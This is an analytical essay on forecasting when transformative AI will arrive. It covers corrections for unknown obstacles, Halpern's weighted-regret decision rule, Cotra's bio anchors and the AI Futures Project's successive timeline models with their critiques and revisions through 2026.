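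Past data can't rule out new obstacles, because a constraint that has hardly mattered so far leaves little trace. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, considered whether AI's poor judgment and unreliable alignment with its users' aims might hold back coding. He thought the trend in coding uplift should already reflect these faults, since they had been reducing uplift all along. But if technical skill improves faster than judgment and alignment, these faults could become the main constraint, and the trend would then slow.

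One test is to look at what careful forecasters have missed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed predictions by 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting AI to advance fast. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of \$16 billion, but the companies reached \$30.4 billion. Public concern about technology was about a third of what they expected. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but slower-than-expected progress did not cause the biggest surprises in this survey.

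Surprises over one year may differ from those over 20 years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 and found that its technical predictions had held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture had not. Nardo expects those areas to matter more from now on. Political surprises could delay transformative AI through a war or a ban, or hasten it through a government-funded race. If a forecast already assumes that governments won't deliberately delay AI, the possibility that they will is no reason to change it, though such delays matter a great deal for the actual date.

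So omissions can make a forecast of transformative AI either too early or too late. A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of ten requirements and ignores alternative routes is more likely to be too late, while one that checks a single requirement is more likely to be too early.

A correction for unknown obstacles can also justify any date. Someone who adds five years because "something always goes wrong" can't explain why it shouldn't be 15. She can add the same five years again in 2031, and no evidence will count against her. To limit the correction, she can state separately how much she trusts the model and what probability she would fall back on if it's wrong. With 80% trust, a model's 70% can only become a figure between 56% (if the fallback is zero) and 76% (if the fallback is 100%). To get from 70% to 20%, she would have to trust the model less than 29%. She should then say that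 she thinks the model is probably wrong and explain why, instead of presenting her forecast as a correction to it.

### Moving the median or widening the tails

A forecaster can apply the formula to every date at once. In this invented example, she trusts a model at 80% and has a much broader distribution to fall back on:

| By the end of | Model output | Fallback | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
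| 2027 | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 2029 | 50% | 15% | 43% |
| 2030 | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| 2035 | 95% | 35% | 83% |
| 2050 | 100% | 60% | 92% |

The median date for AGI moves later by only about five months, from the end of 2029 to the middle of 2030. The date by which AGI is 90% likely moves from 2034 to about 2046. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 rises slightly.

Adding three years to every date in the model output would produce a very different forecast, in which the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls to 2% but AGI is still certain by 2050. To justify this shift, a forecaster would need to know that the missing obstacles will cause a delay and roughly how long it will be. General distrust of a model is a reason to use the wider distribution, but not to add three years.

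Widening a forecast whose median is only three years away moves its average date later, because there is little room for earlier dates and no limit on later ones. This happens even if the forecaster has no opinion about whether the omitted factors cause delay. This asymmetry is probably the most defensible form of the obstacle argument, and it works in the other direction for late forecasts. Someone whose model has a median of 2070 and a narrow spread should, after the same kind of correction, give noticeably more probability to the next ten years.

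Ord later argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable, and many of them have broad distributions themselves. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He also warned that uncertainty doesn't entitle people to choose a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt.

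The two approaches can look alike when forecasters publish only a median instead of the full distribution. Kokotajlo kept the December 2025 model's median and widened both tails, while Lifland moved his median later. A correction that moves the median later may leave the chance of AGI within two years unchanged or even raise it.

### Halpern's objection to a single distribution

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University who reviewed Davidson's report, thought that even a broad distribution could hide too much. The report estimated the chance of AGI from how long researchers had been trying to build it. Halpern considered Davidson's estimate as reasonable as any other if the aim was a single number, but said he wouldn't bet money on it.

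One of Halpern's complaints was about unknown unknowns. He suspected that the more Davidson had thought about the problem, the more relevant factors he had found, and that ten clever people would find still more. For example, a government hostile to AI research might come to power, or a country might attack a rival that had just made a major breakthrough. Halpern also pointed out that if AGI takes three breakthroughs in sequence, someone would have to recalculate the model's parameters after each one, because the first might attract enough money or political opposition to change the chances of the second.

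Halpern's deeper objection was to using a single probability distribution at all. A coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias is completely unknown both seem to have a 50% chance of landing heads. After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule gives 11/12 for the other. The initial figure of 50% doesn't show this difference. Halpern wanted Davidson to keep a set of distributions, each weighted by confidence in it, and to say how people should use them to make decisions.

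Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe the rule he prefers. The regret of an action is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best available action in the same circumstances. For each distribution $i$, the rule calculates the expected regret and multiplies it by the weight $\alpha_i$, where the largest weight is 1. It then selects the action whose worst result is smallest:

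$$\min_{\text{action}}\ \max_i\ \alpha_i\,E_i[\text{regret}].$$

In their example, a delivery robot has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Continuing has a payoff of 10,000 if one cupcake is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back has a payoff of zero either way, and opening the box to check subtracts 4,999 from the payoff of whatever the robot then does. If the two cases are equally likely, checking has a slightly higher expected payoff than the alternatives. If either case has a 51% chance, the best choice switches to continuing or going back. Under the regret rule with equal weights, the worst regret is 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for each alternative, and checking remains best until one case has about twice the weight of the other. This stability is useful to AI forecasters, none of whom can tell 49% from 51%.

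Davidson agreed that his report probably left out unknown unknowns, and said people should treat it as only one perspective on when AGI will arrive. He used a single distribution because he wanted to begin with the simplest analysis. To compare decision rules, he would also have had to list the possible actions and work out the value of each one for each arrival date.

He did offer a toy decision about whether to invest in AI safety research:

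| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Of five equally weighted distributions, four imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. Investing has an expected payoff of 3/5, compared with 1 for not investing, so a person who maximises the expected payoff doesn't invest. A person who follows the regret rule does invest, because the worst regret from investing is 1, if AGI is far away, and the worst regret from not investing is 2, if it is near.

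The example shows how the rule can favour caution, but the result depends heavily on the weights. If the four "far" distributions all represent the same view, counting them separately makes no difference to a rule that depends only on the worst case. Someone who considers that view four times as plausible as the other should presumably give the "near" distribution a weight of 1/4. The weighted regret from not investing then falls to 1/2, and the rule also recommends not investing. So using Halpern's rule still requires judging how plausible an early arrival is.

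The rule's recommendation also depends on which options are compared. With equal weights again, and a new project worth 3.5 if AGI is far away and nothing if it is near, the worst regrets become 3.5 for investing in safety, 2.5 for not investing and 3 for the new project. The rule now recommends not investing, even though nobody has learned anything about AGI and the rule doesn't select the new project. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that regret depends on the available options. For a government with hundreds of possible policies, choosing which ones to compare could matter as much as the forecast.

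Evidence changes the weights according to how well each distribution predicted it. If one distribution gave a 4% chance to an event that happened and another gave it 40%, weights that started equal become 0.1 and 1. With enough evidence, one distribution far outweighs the rest, and the rule leads to the same choice as maximising the expected payoff. But Halpern and Leung stress that this way of updating is appropriate only if the process behind the observations stays the same, as it does when someone keeps tossing one coin. Halpern objected to Davidson that a breakthrough can change the process.

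## How forecasters have corrected their models, and how the corrections fared

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report and the AI Futures Project's models are old enough to compare with later events. None of the milestones they forecast has arrived, so most of the evidence concerns the models' inputs rather than their predicted dates.

### Cotra's slow algorithms

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford that much, which gave a median of 2052. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Mother Jones reported that in November 2026 Cotra, then at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she asked for far more and better evidence.

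Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to the predicted growth of effective compute (the computation in a training run, adjusted for better algorithms). Cotra, and later Davidson, who extended her model, expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox checked this in 2025 against Epoch AI's data and found 10.7-fold growth. The two forecasters were nearly right about spending and chip prices, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% they assumed.

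A faster growth rate shortens the whole wait. If growth were constant, putting 10.7 in place of 3.6 would cut a wait of 32 years to

$$32\times\frac{\log 3.6}{\log 10.7}\approx 17\text{ years},$$

and move the date from 2052 to 2037. A tenfold error in the computation required, by contrast, moves the date by less than two years. This is why the anchors that critics found most absurd, such as the one based on all the computation in evolutionary history, hardly mattered. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the human-brain anchor for tasks of hours to days would barely have changed the estimate.

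Cotra had based her 30% mainly on one paper about image recognition. It found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, which is an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered the 70% partly because researchers could aim directly at a simple image benchmark, which they couldn't do for a transformative system. She also lowered it because such a system might need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

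The second reason is close to the breakthrough argument. Using the paper's unadjusted 70% in the simple formula would have brought the date forward to about 2046, so Cotra's allowance for difficulties missing from the data accounts for more than a third of the gap between 2052 and 2037. Most of the rest arose because the image data were a poor guide to progress on the largest models. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model, and that some readers would reasonably adjust the figure the other way.

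Her model also left out AI that helps with AI research. Davidson's 2023 version added it and gave a median of 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into that version, it gave 2030. The 2030 date is still only a forecast, but the growth rates are measurements, and they show that the original model assumed growth that was too slow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that a new paradigm would make the whole calculation irrelevant. He expected this to make AGI arrive sooner, because people would be looking hard for a better method and would probably find one before the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, no shift of that size has happened. Reasoning models sped up progress on long tasks in 2024, but this only steepened an existing trend.

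Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research made the different criticism that Cotra should have given quantities such as algorithmic progress a range instead of a single value. A range for algorithmic progress alone would have put more probability on early dates, including the years around 2030, to which her report gave less than 10%.

### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept the date because the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years and moving the story to 2028 or 2029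 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

The model published with the scenario forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a company's programming staff would be if every programmer were as good as the company's best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The model's median was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model rested on confused thinking or left something out.

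That June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. The model began with METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, which was then 15 minutes, and assumed that this time horizon would double in 4.5 months. In one version of the curve, to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then have a finite sum:

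$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}.$$

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. When one reader set the starting point to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date for the superhuman coder moved only to 2035. Titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

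Titotal also ran the model's equation for AI-assisted research backwards in time. It implied that AI progress was already about two thirds faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at only 3 to 30%. The simulation did not use the curve that the forecasters had fitted to a research benchmark, because they had chosen the relevant dates by judgement.

The forecasters paid titotal \$500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct a graph that didn't represent their model. But AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo had argued that a model limited to well-measured factors would leave out some of the most important ones. They defended the accelerating curve by saying that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier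 than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Lifland accepted that having so many adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

Titotal was right that 11 data points couldn't support that particular curve. This makes the date less trustworthy, but it doesn't reveal whether the date was too early or too late. The AI Futures Project gave its own answer in December 2025, when it released a new model. With every input at its median value, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

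| What the forecasters changed | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Estimates of several inputs, mostly the growth of time horizons | about 1 year later |
| Less help from AI in research before the milestone | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiments that need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of these five years came from slower progress than expected on METR's measure. Most of the rest came from revising the model. The old version had ignored diminishing returns. In it, if AI permanently doubled research effort, the pace of software progress also doubled permanently, even though new ideas get harder to find. The old version also had a bug in how it calculated AI's speedup of research before the milestone, the same part that titotal had tested by running it backwards. The new model's median case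 kept the accelerating curve, which had drawn the most criticism.

The obstacle argument is most persuasive in Lifland's case. He had pushed his forecast later to allow for mistakes he couldn't name, and several did turn up, all in the direction he had guessed. He said in December 2025, and again in August 2026, that 2030 looked more accurate than December 2028.

### Correcting the new model

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI gets better at coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, it acquires research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments, until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher and the company no longer needs human ones. In the third, AI improves itself. Whether progress speeds up at this stage depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In 38% of simulations it did, so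 each doubling of research speed came sooner than the last, even without more computing power.

Lifland again moved the date of the Automated Coder later, from late 2030 to mid 2032. He did this mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes, but also because the model had no separate term for a shortage of training data. The date by which he was 90% confident of an Automated Coder moved much further, from 2062 to 2085.

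Yet he moved the model's date for AI that matches top experts 1.5 years earlier. The AI Futures Project explained that he did so because the model left out automated hardware research and automation of the wider economy. Together, his two corrections cut the time between the milestones by about three years. He thought unknown mistakes would probably slow this later stage as well, but that the known omissions mattered more.

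Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened both tails, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. Of the abilities that critics said were missing, he found continual learning and learning from less data the most plausible. But he doubted that AI needed either one to automate most AI research. Large stores of notes and frequent retraining might work instead, and the faster research would then produce the missing abilities. He also thought progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two.

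In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid 2030, and made a similar change to Kokotajlo's. METR had revised its measurements, new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, and the two forecasters now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

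A number that a forecaster can cut by two thirds after seeing one model is a weak foundation, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged in August. The update added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. It is unclear what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, and perhaps no finite length does. The update gave uplift the most weight because it is easier to say how much an Automated Coder should speed up programming.

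But they had to take uplift largely from what employees reported. The speed-up in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Uplift minus one, which the method extrapolates, therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project corrected this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. With his other guesses unchanged, doubling times of two, 3.5 and five months give waits of about 8, 15 and 21 months, so his choice of five months over 3.5 added about six months to the forecast.

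Revenue is a more direct sign that AI is useful, and it had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much of a company's computing power serves customers. It also isn't obvious how much revenue would show that an Automated Coder had arrived.

Lifland still moved his forecast later to allow for unknown limitations, but by less than he had for the AI 2027 model, because he thought the new one was better tested. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, found the model overconfident. He cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The formula for out-of-model risk gives the same adjustments if a forecaster puts 80% weight on the model and otherwise expects a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035.

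Halstead made corrections in both directions for the stage after the Automated Coder. In a quarter of simulations, he set a minimum of six months before AI could match top experts, in case some research steps can't be sped up. He also gave each simulation a maximum time, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for AI that speeds up chip design and production.

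Training a new AI system is a good example of a step that nobody can hurry. Until that summer, a company in the model could benefit from a better algorithm without first training a new system with it. Adding the training time made very fast progress less likely. The forecasters found this omission while working on proposals for slowing AI down, and they warned that there might be others like it.

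In August the authors also changed what their forecasts meant. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays. In practice the authors had hardly thought about such delays, and some had assumed there would be none. From then on, every forecast assumed the fastest technically feasible pace, so comparisons with their older dates are a little uncertain.

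### The surprise of November 2026

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline among the authors, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

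In the model, AI masters coding before research, so the new forecast implies that the Automated Coder will also arrive by 2027. The superhuman coder is a slightly harder milestone, but it would presumably follow soon after. If so, December 2028 was closer than 2030, and Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes moved his forecast the wrong way. The original model would have been nearly right partly by luck, because it overestimated how much AI would help research, and AI then turned out to help more than the model's authors expected when they corrected it.

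They reached the new forecast in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | mid 2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
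| Keeping only the full model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on information from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if Anthropic's staff and models overrate the help they get from AI, that one error would make several of the dates too early. At the lower end of METR's range, the total acceleration is 1.3 times and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain. AI would then be speeding up progress only 1.24 times, and there would be much less acceleration to explain.

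The last method also relies on the model's structure being right. Even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up below 4%, so fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulations would have passed the test. If the structure is right and only the input values were poor, those simulations are the best guide to what comes next. But such an unlikely result may mean that the structure is wrong, and then the surviving simulations are wrong in the same way. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of about 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, so the result depends a good deal on which observations they chose to match. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

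Others who follow the evidence closely drew weaker conclusions from it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some were overreacting. He thought most of what METR found should already have been clear from what the companies were saying.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argued from OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI that the forecasts are still far too fast. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or extensions of METR's chart had predicted. Real work is messier than a benchmark. Naam's criticism weakens forecasts based on time horizons more than those based on the speed of research. But Lifland and colleagues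 need AI to take over whole research jobs, including the messy parts, so they can't ignore the OpenAI figures. Four months is a short period from which to judge a trend, both for Naam and for the people he criticises.

### Forecasters who mark their own work

The AI Futures Project also compares the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had raised this estimate to about 75% by July, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%. Kokotajlo also used the comparison to forecast that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid 2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

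The result depends on how they average. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58 and 66%, while averaging over the individual predictions gave 75 or 84%. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up from AI, which matters most for the scenario, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. They replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. They also attributed part of the shortfall to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. This correction is reasonable, but a forecast is hard to grade when the forecasters also have to estimate what happened.

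The authors acknowledged a similar weakness in the summer model. They tried not to look at the results while choosing its inputs, but admitted that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland had seen the output of a simplified version before he chose his inputs. Outsiders can have the same difficulty. Todd was also scoring himself, and found that his figures for the end of 2026 had been too low.

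The forecasters' past medians are harder to reinterpret. In the project's list, AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
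| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |

A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to guess the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she should make it now. Lifland's median moved earlier at every recorded revision from 2021 to April 2025, by 29 years in all, which suggests that he started much too late and adjusted too slowly. In 2021 he deliberately allowed for the possibility that people who work on AI are biased towards early dates. Like Cotra's adjustment to algorithmic progress, that correction now looks like a mistake. His later revisions went both ways, which is a better sign, but each new set of evidence has still moved the forecast by a year or more.

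So the record doesn't support a general rule that forecasters should add time for what their models leave out. Leaving out diminishing returns, the computing power that experiments need and the time it takes to train a new system made forecasts too early. Leaving out AI's help with research made Cotra's forecast too late, and the omission of automated chip production may be making the current model's forecast too late as well. Forecasters found most of these omissions by examining a particular part of a model, and could then estimate their size. Their allowances for omissions they couldn't name have a poorer record, though Lifland's looked good for more than a year.

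There are very few cases, and they aren't independent. Davidson built on Cotra's model, the AI Futures Project built on both, and two of its forecasters made most of the corrections described here. People usually judged a correction by comparing it with a newer forecast, which could also be wrong. One of the few forecast dates that has passed comes from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on the computing power of the brain. He was too early, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who used the same approach around 2000, predicted the late 2020s, and their forecasts look far better today than Moravec's revised one.

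Whether a superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027 would be the first clear test of the recent corrections. Lifland and his colleagues put the chance above 50%, and Mowshowitz puts it below. The result will favour one side, though a single event can't settle which was better calibrated. The forecast assumes that companies and governments don't deliberately slow AI down before then. If they do, as Lifland and his colleagues are urging, the forecast won't be tested.
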